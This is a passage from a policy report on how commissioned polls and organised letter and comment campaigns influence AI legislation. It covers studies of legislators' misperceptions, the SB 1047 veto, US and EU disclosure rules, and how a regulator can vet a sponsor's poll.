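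Politicians may misjudge public opinion because they hear more from one side. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House. Broockman and Skovron had only suggestive evidence that this difference caused the errors, but if it did, that would explain why companies and campaign groups pay to organise letters and calls.

The conservative tilt may not be a general rule. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas said earlier studies had tended to find it. His own later work gave it less support and found that officials' estimates leaned towards their own opinions. A legislator who assumes voters share her views will tend to believe a poll that agrees with her and doubt one that doesn't.

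In 2019 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes published a similar study of senior congressional aides, who read the mail and brief members of Congress before votes. About a hundred aides, a small share of those approached, estimated opinion in their own state or district on issues including the minimum wage and gun sales, and they also made large errors. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information made more skewed estimates.

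This may mean that business groups mislead aides about public opinion, but offices that already misjudge voters may also prefer to meet business groups. An experiment in the same survey gives firmer evidence on a related point, finding that aides were more likely to treat letters from businesses as representative of constituents' views than they were letters from ordinary constituents. This suggests that a company gains by mobilising its workforce, even when the aide knows that the company is behind the letters.

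### Experiments with polls and phone calls

The best evidence that a poll can change a vote comes from New Mexico, where a special session of the legislature in 2008 considered a one-time tax rebate to return part of a budget surplus to residents. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 state House members the results for their districts. Members who received the results voted more in line with opinion in their districts, and because they were chosen at random, the difference can reasonably be attributed to the poll.

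If the interviews were spread evenly, each district had about 150 of them, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. The legislators were therefore responding to fairly rough numbers. The experiment was also small. Alexander Coppock reanalysed it in 2014 and concluded that its true effect was nearly twice as large because the information had spread to legislators who were not given it. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew this claim after finding a coding error. The original result stands, but there is no good evidence that a poll given to one legislator influences colleagues.

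Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried something similar on a much larger scale and mostly failed. They invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website showing opinion in their own districts on eight well-known issues, including abortion and the minimum wage. The invitations said that the data came from a large academic survey and that no party or interest group was involved. Only 11% of legislators looked at it despite repeated emails and a round of phone calls, and 2.3% did in a second experiment.

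The legislators who looked at the figures learned little from them. On a given issue, Kalla and Porter gave some of them figures for their district, others only figures for their region of the country, and others nothing. Two weeks after the last invitation, another academic asked the legislators to estimate opinion in their districts. Those who had seen district figures on an issue were off by about 18 points on average, as were those who had seen no figures on it. Only around one in five of the legislators who had logged in answered this survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, though it would probably have detected a large one.

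How each group received the numbers helps reconcile the two results. Legislators in New Mexico received one figure on one bill shortly before they had to vote on it. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to visit a website to read about familiar national issues, and they had already taken positions on most of them. A lobbyist's poll on a pending bill is much closer to the New Mexico letter. As with the tax rebate, few voters have strong opinions about AI bills, and legislators have little besides polls to go on.

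But neither experiment used a poll that an interested party had paid for. The New Mexico legislators had no obvious reason to distrust the source. A legislator who gets the same figure from a lobbyist may discount or ignore it, and nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Experiments have also tested organised contact. Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition pressing New Hampshire's legislature to pass a smoke-free workplace bill, and found that emails from its supporters made legislators more likely to vote for it. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents about a bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Broockman and Skovron, citing these studies, noted that a few dozen calls can be enough to influence legislators.

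Those callers were real constituents, and many officials would say they deserve a hearing. But a paid campaign can easily generate a few dozen calls. Consultants charged $25 to $75 for a citizen's letter in 2001, so 30 letters to one legislator would have cost $750 to $2,250. The experiments do not show whether legislators would have responded the same way if they had known that someone had organised the calls.

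### When groups bring up public opinion

Firms do not use evidence of public opinion in every policy dispute. Flöthe's *Representation through information?* (2019) examined the written statements that interest groups and experts submitted to German parliamentary hearings on 34 proposals. It looked for claims about what the public, or a part of it such as families, wanted. Citizen groups made such claims more often than business groups, professional associations and experts.

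Business groups have a reason to talk to officials about technical matters rather than public opinion. They know how a rule would affect production or costs, and officials can't easily get that information elsewhere. Flöthe (2019), in *Technocratic or Democratic Interest Representation?*, noted that earlier research had found that interest groups in general supplied mostly technical information. A chip manufacturer probably helps its case more by telling an agency that a test is impossible to perform than by citing a poll.

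Two of Flöthe's other findings are useful for interpreting AI polls. Groups cited public opinion more when more of the public agreed with them, so officials hear about opinion mainly from the side it favours. Groups also cited it more when defending the status quo than when seeking change, perhaps because politicians fear being blamed if a change goes wrong. However, Flöthe counted all kinds of claims about public opinion, and many were not based on polls. Her evidence also comes from a country where committees invite the speakers.

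Ken Kollman reached a similar conclusion about the United States in his 1998 book *Outside Lobbying*, which drew on interviews with interest group leaders. He argued that a public campaign shows policymakers that voters care about an issue and also makes more voters care. Groups therefore have most reason to go public when their position is popular, or when the voters who agree with them feel strongly. A group with an unpopular position is usually better off talking to officials in private, because a public campaign would reveal how unpopular the position is.

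If Kollman is right, a public campaign is itself some evidence of genuine support. Commissioned polls make that evidence less reliable, because a trade association that chooses the wording can announce a majority for an unpopular policy. A firm can also buy letters even when voters do not feel strongly. Officials who take a campaign as a sign of voters' interest are assuming that campaigns are hard to run without it, and consultants have made them easier to run.

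Serlin and You studied how lobbying in general affects the link between voters and legislators. They compared the ideology of interest groups, members of Congress and their constituents on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. More conservative groups tended to lobby representatives of more conservative districts, so groups often approached legislators whose voters already agreed with them. Lobbying moved legislators' votes only slightly, and on average towards district opinion. Because groups don't report which legislators they lobby, Serlin and You inferred these contacts from lobbyists' campaign donations.

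In Switzerland, where referendums show what voters want, Nathalie Giger and Heike Klüver found that legislators with ties to groups such as industry associations were more likely to vote against their constituents, while those with ties to groups promoting a cause, such as environmentalists, were less likely to. Technology trade associations are the first kind of group.

An experiment by Anne Rasmussen and Simon Otjes suggests why an industry association would want a poll. They gave elected politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands information about what the public and interest groups thought of hypothetical proposals. Public opinion strongly affected how the politicians said they would vote, while interest groups' positions mainly reinforced politicians who already agreed with them. A lobbyist may therefore have a better chance of persuading politicians who disagree with the industry by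 saying that voters oppose a bill than by saying that the industry does. However, the politicians in the experiment had no reason to doubt the figures, whereas in real meetings the figures come from the lobbyist.

### Comments by the million

Agency officials have less reason than legislators to follow public opinion, because they aren't elected and their decisions have to withstand legal challenges. Mass comment campaigns send an agency thousands of identical or nearly identical messages, usually through a form on a sponsor's website. Steven Balla and colleagues studied US Environmental Protection Agency rules from 2012 to 2016 and found that the agency was generally less responsive to these campaigns than to other comments.

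The difference makes sense given what each kind of comment contains. An agency that receives a form letter from 50,000 people learns that they hold a view, which it may already have known. A ten-page comment from a single company may identify an error in the agency's cost estimate, and if the agency ignores it, the company can raise the point in a lawsuit. These findings suggest that a firm that wants a different rule would do better to spend its money on engineers and lawyers before it buys signatures.

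These agencies make rules under political leaders, who may care about numbers that staff ignore. A large count can be useful in a press conference, or in a hearing where a member of Congress asks why the agency defied the public. Comparing comments with the text of final rules would not reveal that kind of influence.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's bill is a good test because both sides had polls and the outcome is known. The Chamber's figure reached *Politico California* just before the final votes, but it did not stop the bill. According to The American Prospect, the Assembly's initial count that day was 41 to 9, and an earlier version had passed the Senate by 32 to 1.

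Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, although more voters supported it than opposed it in seven of the eight polls. Supporters' polls did not get them what they wanted, but it is harder to say whether the Chamber's did. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention polls or public opinion. Newsom wrote that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored how and where companies used their systems.

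Newsom's objection was almost the opposite of the Chamber's. The Chamber's pollster had told voters that the bill would burden small startups, while Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not predict that companies would leave. He also rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave the issue to the federal government.

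A veto message isn't a full account of a governor's motives. Politicians choose reasons that sound good, and few would admit to following a business association's poll. Newsom was also under pressure from people who mattered more to him than the poll's 1,005 respondents. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi had come out against it the next day. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's Covid rules, to lobby him. The startup investor Y Combinator had hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Any of these could have affected the decision without a poll.

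Public support for AI safety rules may have influenced what Newsom wrote, if not what he did. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe and promised to work on an alternative. A year later he signed SB 53. He would have had less reason to make that promise if he had thought voters opposed such rules, though he may simply have believed what he wrote.

### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

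TechNet finished the interviews for its 76% poll four weeks before the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws. The result shows that a large majority in a press release does not guarantee votes, but it understates the support the ban had. The House had passed the ban in May, and its Senate supporters were negotiating a five-year version shortly before the vote. After that compromise collapsed, the remaining supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a ban that was going to lose. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

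The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes the opposition that brought down the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors, a coalition of 40 state attorneys general and civil society groups objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first supported the ban but turned against it because it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives. Tennessee had already passed a law against unauthorised AI copies of musicians' voices. For a Republican senator, a letter from her party's governors is a more direct guide to political risk than a national poll.

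Many people also saw the ban as industry-driven, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. A poll from a technology trade association could do little to change that impression and might have strengthened it.

There is no more evidence that polls by opponents of the ban moved senators than that TechNet's failed to, since the governors and attorneys general would have objected without the opponents' polls. Common Sense Media published its 59% result in May, and the Institute for Family Studies published its 55% result in June. Opponents could still claim that these polls worked, because both concerned the bill before the Senate and the outcome was the one they wanted. TechNet was also planning a longer campaign. It polled again in November, when Republican leaders were trying to revive preemption, and that attempt failed too.

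### The repeal of net neutrality

In December 2017 the FCC repealed the net neutrality rules, as the broadband industry had campaigned for it to do. The vote was three to two, with the three Republican members in the majority. The industry had paid for more than 8.5 million comments, nearly all of them fake, so this could be the most successful campaign to simulate public support on record.

The campaign probably did not change the outcome. Ajit Pai had voted against the rules as a commissioner in 2015, and he announced his plan to repeal them in April 2017, just as the campaign was starting. His party held the majority. The FCC stated in its decision that it did not make policy by counting the comments on each side. A simple count favoured keeping the rules, so it would have been hard to justify the repeal that way.

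Opinion research didn't stop the repeal either. In a University of Maryland survey published two days before the vote, 83% of respondents, and three-quarters of Republicans, opposed repeal after hearing arguments from both sides. Accounts differ on whether the commissioners voted on their view of the law and the economics or on party lines. Either way, the decision was already settled, and the comments and the survey gave each side something to quote.

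### Why a win does not show that the poll worked

Congress passes only a few bills in every hundred, so a group that opposes a bill usually wins whatever it does. A trade association can therefore commission a poll, see a bill fail and report this to its members as a success even if the poll made no difference. Of the six competition bills that the House Judiciary Committee approved in 2021, Congress eventually passed only the two mildest, on merger filing fees and on where states can bring antitrust cases. American Edge could cite its polls as a reason the other four failed, but those bills would have faced difficult odds anyway.

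The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because sponsors choose which bills to spend money on. Suppose an association opposes 20 bills, of which ten have a 10% chance of passing and ten have a 60% chance. It commissions polls only on the second ten, and each poll cuts the chance of passing to 50%. On average, five of the polled bills pass and one of the others does. An observer who compares the two groups would conclude that polling makes a bill five times as likely to become law, even though each poll helped the association.

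A sponsor could find out more by repeating Butler and Nickerson's experiment. It could poll 40 districts, give the results to 20 of the legislators, chosen at random, before a vote, and compare how the two groups voted. Firms routinely test advertisements this way. They have less reason to publish a test of lobbying, because it would embarrass the legislators if the polls changed their votes and the pollster if they did not.

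### Other uses for a poll

A poll that changes no votes can still be worth its price, because some officials have already made up their minds and need a reason to give in public. Serlin and You noted that interest groups use polling to help legislators "justify and frame their positions". Broadband executives wanted their comments to give Pai the same kind of public justification. For this purpose a poll only has to be quotable, and a legislator who wants to cite 76% gains nothing from a better questionnaire that produces 55%.

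Sponsors also want press coverage, because politicians rely on the news media more than on polls, and news about public opinion often consists of poll results. When a legislator reads a result in a newspaper, the story may leave out the sponsor's name or the wording of the question. The coverage also reaches investors, donors and other lobbyists, who may decide that a bill is in trouble and act accordingly.

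Opponents of a rule can also use polls to create doubt. In late August 2024 a California legislator could have read one poll showing that 28% of voters supported SB 1047 and another showing that 70% did. Without time to compare the questions, she might reasonably have ignored both. That helps opponents more than supporters, because existing law stays in place when legislators are unsure. Creating doubt did not work in California's legislature, where legislators had mostly made up their minds. Colson and Ball's joint poll, which could have resolved some of the doubt, came out two weeks after they voted.

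## Disclosure rules for polls and grassroots campaigns

No U.S. federal law requires the publisher of a poll about a bill to say who paid for it. The main disclosure rules come from pollsters' professional bodies and have no legal force. Lobbying and election laws cover some campaigns that solicit letters, calls and endorsements, but these laws vary by state, and federal lobbying law does not cover most such campaigns.

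### What pollsters must publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. The code requires researchers who release results to name the sponsor and the original funder, if different. They must publish the exact wording of every question they report, along with anything earlier in the interview that could reasonably have influenced the answers. They must also explain how they found respondents, whether they paid them, how they weighted the results and what they did to keep out bots. They have 30 days to answer requests for other details, such as the number of interviews behind a subgroup's figure.

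Polling organisations can also join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative. Under its *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021), members agree to publish largely the same information as soon as they release a report.

The rule on earlier questions would help readers of a poll like Zogby's for the road builders, in which 20 questions came before the one about the gasoline tax. But the pollster would not have to publish the answers to those 20 questions. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, a page that combines the rules with older guidance, limits the duty to the wording of unreleased questions that could have affected a released one. Under this guidance TechNet could have announced that 76% of voters wanted a single national AI policy, printed the identical question from earlier in the interview, and kept its 71% result private. (In fact its questionnaire showed both.)

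The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* lets a client keep unpublished findings confidential unless they cast doubt on the published ones. Member firms must publish full tables within two working days, with the questions in the order asked.

ESOMAR and WAPOR, two international associations of market and opinion researchers, jointly published the *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014). It defines a poll's sponsor as whoever paid for it and requires pollsters to report the share of "don't know" answers whenever that share would significantly affect how people read the result.

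| | AAPOR | British Polling Council | ESOMAR and WAPOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be named | The sponsor, and the original funder if different | The client | Whoever paid |
| Deadline for full details | On release | Two working days | 24 hours |
| Unpublished parts of the same poll | Wording of questions that could have influenced published answers | Findings that cast doubt on published ones | The researcher must keep the right to publish everything if the client's version distorts the results |
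| When a private poll comes under the rules | When its results become public | When the client or its agent publishes results | When the client releases results |

All three sets of rules apply to one poll at a time. If a client commissions five polls and publishes only the one most favorable to it, none of the rules requires the client or the pollster to mention the other four.

### Clients nobody has heard of

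In January 2024 The Daily Telegraph published a YouGov poll commissioned by the Conservative Britain Alliance, which had no website or public profile. As far as the British Polling Council knew, the Alliance had not registered with the Electoral Commission or with Companies House, the register of British companies. In *YouGov MRP poll for Conservative Britain Alliance*, the Council found no reason to think that YouGov had broken the rules. YouGov had named the client, and any further information about the Alliance was outside the Council's remit.

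A front group could meet the British requirement by buying a poll in its own name. AAPOR's code also requires the original funder's name, but a pollster can only disclose a funder it knows about, and the client may not volunteer that information.

Leaks are another way round the British rules. In 2014 The Guardian reported a private poll by the firm ICM in four constituencies held by the Liberal Democrats. ICM quickly published its tables but described the client only as a "member of the Liberal Democrats". The British Polling Council accepted this in its *Statement concerning private polls*, because ICM had to name the client only if the client or someone acting for it had released the results, and nobody knew who had leaked them. Within days Matthew Oakeshott, a Liberal Democrat peer, admitted that he had paid for the polling.

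### Pollsters are bound, but clients are free

The codes apply to researchers, who must also protect their clients' confidentiality. AAPOR requires a pollster to withhold a client's findings until the client authorises their release, so a message test can stay private indefinitely. The pollster must tell the client what to disclose if the client publishes the results, but the client has not promised to follow the code. Under AAPOR's guidance, a client that has released results is responsible for disclosure, and pollsters should refer requests to that client.

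AAPOR suggests that its members close this gap with a contract clause allowing the pollster to release the minimum information even if the client objects. ESOMAR and WAPOR also recommend contracts that give the researcher some control over what the client publishes. A client who dislikes such a clause can hire a firm that doesn't insist on it.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research claims authority over all public opinion researchers and says it will censure non-members who fail to disclose their methods. In 1997 it publicly criticised Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster who was not a member, for refusing to release the research behind his claim that at least 60% of Americans supported each part of the party's "Contract with America". Luntz remained one of the best-known pollsters in the country, which suggests censure is a mild penalty.

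The code also requires pollsters to correct their clients' factual distortions, in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the client made them. A firm following this rule would have had reason to correct TechNet's November 2025 release, which dropped the word "national" from a statement about security standards. However, the rule exempts differences of interpretation, and a pollster who wants to keep a client has an incentive to see a distortion as one.

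None of these bodies guarantees that a question is fair. The British Polling Council's *Making A Complaint* says the Council cannot respond to complaints about question wording or sampling if the firm has published both. A British firm could have asked the California Chamber of Commerce's question about SB 1047 without breaking the Council's rules.

### Grassroots campaigns in American law

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, the main federal law on lobbying, requires lobbyists to report on their work every quarter and on their political contributions twice a year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). But only direct contact with officials triggers the duty to register. A firm that only runs grassroots campaigns for clients does not have to register, however much they pay it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying*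 (2008).

In 2007, Congress considered requiring more disclosure of grassroots lobbying. One proposal would have made registered lobbyists report their larger grassroots campaigns. Another would have made firms register once clients paid them more than a set amount in a quarter ($25,000 or $50,000, depending on the version) to generate letters and calls. Groups that relied on their own employees and volunteers would have stayed exempt. The Senate removed the provisions by amendment, and Congress passed the rest of the bill.

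That law tightened the rules for coalitions that lobby directly. A registered lobbyist now has to name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards a client's lobbying and actively helps plan or direct it. A coalition that only organises letters and endorsements doesn't have to name its funders.

Many states go further, but the exact number is unclear. The Institute for Justice's *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (2015) counted 36 states whose laws could reach grassroots lobbying. In 14 of them, the law doesn't mention grassroots lobbying but defines lobbying broadly enough to cover it. The Institute for Free Speech's *Free Speech Index* (2022) found 19 states with no such law, which leaves 31 that have one. The counts probably differ because the two organisations classified broad definitions differently. Both organisations campaign against these laws.

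Washington State has one of the more demanding systems. According to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Grassroots Lobbying*, a sponsor must register after spending more than $1,500 in a month or $3,000 in three months on a campaign to get the public to influence state legislation. During the legislative session, and for 30 days before it, the sponsor must register within 24 hours of the campaign's first public appearance. At other times it has five days. Any advertisement or mass communication that costs $1,000 or more must list the campaign's top five contributors. An organisation can alert its own members to a bill without reporting the cost, so a trade association can mobilise its member firms.

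State disclosure rules for grassroots campaigns differ in what they require and when they apply. *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025), an alert by the law firm Wiley, reports that spending over $5,000 on grassroots campaigns can trigger reporting requirements in New York and California. In Pennsylvania, publications that urge people to act on an issue must name whoever made or financed them. Minnesota's law applies only to spending above $50,000, while Nebraska's has no minimum, according to the Institute for Free Speech. Vermont and Tennessee require reports on spending but not on donors.

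California has stricter rules for ballot measure campaigns. Advertisements by committees that support or oppose a measure must name the committee's three largest funders of $50,000 or more, with shorter lists for small or brief advertisements, according to *Political Advertising Disclosure* (2025), a guide from the state's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC). The rule also covers the committees' emails and every public page of their websites. A committee formed mainly to support or oppose a measure must also send the FPPC a list of its top ten contributors once it has raised $1 million, and the FPPC publishes these lists. A campaign for a bill in the legislature falls under the lobbying rules, which do not require funders' names on every email.

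### Disclosure in the European Union

The EU's Transparency Register covers more kinds of influence than US federal law. Under the 2021 agreement that governs it, organising grassroots initiatives and commissioning opinion polls count as lobbying. But organisations declare only a single estimate of their annual lobbying costs, so nobody can look up what a company spent on a particular poll. The European Commission and Parliament enforce registration mainly by refusing unregistered lobbyists some kinds of access, such as meetings, so a company that hires a pollster and never asks for a meeting loses little by not registering.

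The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence an election, referendum, law or regulation. Each advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, identifies the vote or legislation concerned, and shows whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. A more detailed notice gives the amount spent. If American Edge had bought its newsletter messages in Brussels under this regulation, each one would have carried this label.

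Under the regulation, a label might name only the front group if a company pays all of the group's costs without formally controlling it. It may also be hard to prove that a message was designed to influence legislation if it doesn't mention any, so a video like the ones Build American AI paid influencers to make, which presented Chinese AI as a threat, might not be covered. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so two of the largest online advertising businesses don't carry these labels.

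### Comments on proposed rules

Federal agencies seldom ask who organised the comments they receive. In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that advises other agencies on procedure, issued Recommendation 2021-1 on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Conference encouraged agencies to use software that groups identical or nearly identical comments, and to flag comments they identify as computer-generated. It also said that people who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to ask an agency to remove or anonymise those comments. It took no position on how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments on each side.

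The New York Attorney General's office had proposed reforms a month earlier, in its report on the net neutrality comments, and Next TV listed four. The office wanted advocacy groups to confirm people's consent before sending messages in their names, and agencies to hold the groups and their contractors more accountable. It also asked lawmakers to strengthen laws against deceptive comments, and agencies to set up technical barriers to automated bulk submissions.

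These measures would make it harder to invent supporters or impersonate real people, but none of the four would reveal who paid for a campaign that recruits real signers. The broadband industry could have followed all of them and still hidden its part in the net neutrality campaign.

Agencies can ask who funded the research submitted to them. In 2013 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace hazards, did this when it sought comments on proposed limits for silica dust. Answering was voluntary, and a group of senators objected that the request might discourage comments. An agency writing AI rules could ask the same about polls.

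### Constitutional limits and the case for anonymity

The First Amendment protects speech, association and the right to petition the government, so American courts examine disclosure laws closely. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying law of 1946 but read it narrowly. It reasoned that Congress had not banned any lobbying and only wanted to know who was being hired to lobby, who was paying them and how much. The justices worried about interest groups "masquerading as proponents of the public weal", and allowed Congress to make lobbyists disclose pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". When Congress replaced the 1946 law in 1995, it chose to leave such campaigns out.

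Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaving her name and address off leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to include that information. It found that an unknown author's name would tell most readers little, and that making her give it could discourage her from speaking.

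A company that spends $10 million on a campaign is much closer to *Harriss* than to *McIntyre*, because people can infer a great deal about its interest in the outcome from its name. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2008 that courts would probably uphold a federal law that covered only paid campaigns above a certain size and required only disclosure. A group could still seek an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that its members would face harassment. That protection goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court refused to let Alabama obtain the NAACP's membership list.

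The drafting of such laws has since become more important because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the state had demanded far more information than it needed. Washington's law names only people who gave to a particular grassroots campaign, so it should be easier to defend than New York's. According to the Institute for Free Speech, New York can require a group running such a campaign to name everyone who has given it more than $2,500 over its lifetime.

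The institute's strongest practical argument against these broad laws is that they can misrepresent donors' views. A farmer may give money to an environmental group but support a farm bill that the group opposes. A law that lists all the group's donors would make the farmer look like an opponent of the bill. Names also stay in public databases for years, and the institute argues that some donors will give nothing rather than risk harassment.

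These arguments are more persuasive for individuals than for companies. An engineer at an AI company who donates to a group campaigning for stricter rules might reasonably worry about her job. OpenAI had no comparable reason to keep its name off the Parents & Kids coalition's website, since it had already announced its support for the ballot measure.

### Whether naming a sponsor changes minds

Disclosure is worthwhile only if people use the information. In an experiment published in 2007, the communication scholar Michael Pfau and colleagues showed people messages from corporate front groups. The messages shifted attitudes in the corporate sponsor's favour and improved the front group's image. When participants later learned who was behind the group, those gains faded and the sponsor's image suffered.

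In 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler reported a similar pattern for election advertising. Attack ads from an unknown group worked better than those from a candidate, largely because viewers found the group more credible. Information about the group's donors reduced that advantage.

Knowing who supports a measure can also help people who know little else about it. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance measures. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles County and found that those who knew little about the measures' contents but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters.

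Some research suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice less reliable. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a closer view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they expected listeners to discount their advice or felt that the warning gave them licence. Listeners did discount the advice, but not enough, and their estimates were worse than those of people who had received no warning. A trade association that has to name itself as a poll's sponsor might likewise feel free to write a more slanted question.

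Gabriel Madson and Sunshine Hillygus found in 2020 that Americans considered a poll more credible when its results matched their own opinions. A sponsor's name could therefore give a policy's opponents a reason to dismiss a poll they already disliked, but have little effect on the policy's supporters.

All of these studies tested members of the public. Legislators may make better use of a sponsor's name, because they have staff and know the trade associations that lobby them, but nobody has tested this.

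### Who could have learned of the sponsor, and when

The Chamber of Commerce disclosed that it had paid for its poll on SB 1047, so a rule requiring pollsters to name sponsors would have added nothing. The wording of the question went online later on the day the Assembly voted, according to The American Prospect. AAPOR's code calls for pollsters to publish the wording when they release a poll. The British rules would have allowed the pollster two working days, so the Assembly could have voted before anyone outside the campaign had read the question.

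AAPOR's rule on sponsors would have made more difference to the other side's poll, because it would have required David Binder Research to name its client, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, along with the 77% figure.

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition did not publish a poll, so only campaign and lobbying rules could have exposed its funder. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, retold The San Francisco Standard's findings for a software company's blog. He wrote that a February flyer named OpenAI in legally required fine print, and that the fine print was gone by March. By then the coalition had switched from promoting the ballot measure to seeking support for its policy priorities.

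That change probably explains why the name disappeared. California's advertising rules apply to messages that support or oppose a ballot measure, and a list of principles may not count as such a message. The coalition now wanted the legislature to act. If its work counted as grassroots lobbying, the first report covering March would not have been due until the end of April, about four weeks after the newspaper's story, and that report might have named only the coalition.

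The groups could have found OpenAI's name in public records if they had known where to look. FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* lists OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the only major contributor supporting one measure, with $10 million, the amount OpenAI had pledged to the Parents & Kids measure. But the measure appears there as the "AI Companion Chatbot" safety act, apparently an earlier title, so someone searching for the coalition's name could easily have missed it. The list also does not show when the money arrived.

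| Rule | Chamber of Commerce poll | Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR code | Sponsor and wording, on release | Does not apply, since there was no poll |
| Federal lobbying law | Does not apply to a state bill | Does not apply to a state campaign |
| California advertising rules for ballot measures | Do not apply to a bill | OpenAI, on February messages promoting the measure, but doubtful in March |
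| California's list of top contributors | Does not apply to a bill | OpenAI, once the committee had raised $1 million and filed its list |
| Washington's grassroots rules, if California had them | Only if the Chamber used the poll in a public campaign | OpenAI, within 24 hours of the public launch on 17 March |

Washington's rules would have fit the coalition best because they cover campaigns about legislation as well as ballot measures. They would probably still not have covered the February emails, which went to selected organisations before the coalition appealed to the general public.

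### Rules and proposals on AI

Most new rules that mention AI concern how people use it to make messages and data, and have little to do with who pays for them. In California, a committee must label an advertisement if AI generated or substantially altered its images, sound or video in ways that would mislead a reasonable person. The rule does not cover text, so a committee can have a language model write a thousand letters to voters without disclosing it.

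From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to require publishers to disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A site like Acutus could try to claim this exemption even if its human checks were very brief.

AAPOR added rules on AI to its code in June 2026. Some companies now sell answers that AI models generate to imitate human respondents. Under the code, researchers may not call such data a poll or survey. If they mix it with real interviews, they must say that some respondents were not human. They must also disclose any use of AI to interview people or process the answers.

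Proposals on the industry's own political activity are much less specific. In June 2026, OpenAI asked groups to be honest about whom they represent, but did not propose a law requiring them to name their funders. In September, Campaign Legal Center called for stronger transparency rules and stricter limits on coordination between candidates and the groups that spend money to elect them. Its proposals cover election spending and would do little to reveal who paid for a poll or a letter to a legislator.

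## How a regulator can test and discount a commissioned poll

A regulator needs to know more than who paid for a poll to decide how much weight to give it, and she can work this out in five steps. The first two need only the sponsor's documents and the third needs published surveys, so an assistant could finish all three in a day. The last two need new interviews, which are worth paying for only if the poll might change the decision.

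### Step 1: Ask for the documents

A regulator should give a poll no weight until she has the sponsor's name, the interview dates, an account of how the pollster found and weighted respondents, and the full questionnaire. Any of these can change what a percentage means. Without the dates of the Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047, for example, nobody could tell that the interviews ended three days before the legislature amended the bill.

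The memo on that poll would fail this test. Rosenblatt did not name the Chamber in it or mention weighting. He printed five questions as "key highlights", which suggests there were others. In his summary he wrote that likely voters felt "great concern" that state laws like SB 1047 would hold back innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions asked about that. A regulator should ask whether he relied on a question he did not print or inferred the concern from the 46% who opposed the bill.

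A regulator should check polls from the other side too. AIPI (2024) lists education, gender, race, engagement with surveys and the 2020 election results as the characteristics used to weight its July sample. Age is not on the list, so she would need to know whether the sample had about the right mix of young and old.

Even the US Supreme Court has accepted a sponsor's summary of its own survey. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), the latest edition of the guidance that American judges use on survey evidence, describes a 1995 case about lawyers who sought clients by mail. The majority relied on the Florida Bar's summary of its consumer survey. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that the summary contained no actual surveys, little about the sample and no explanation of the method.

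If a sponsor refuses to hand over the questionnaire, a regulator can leave the poll out of her evidence. Litigants do not have to present surveys that went against them, but several courts have reasoned that a party that could afford a survey and never ran one probably expected a bad result. A regulator can't draw quite so strong an inference from a refusal, since the sponsor may have other reasons for secrecy, such as plans for a later campaign.

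### Step 2: Read the questions as a court would

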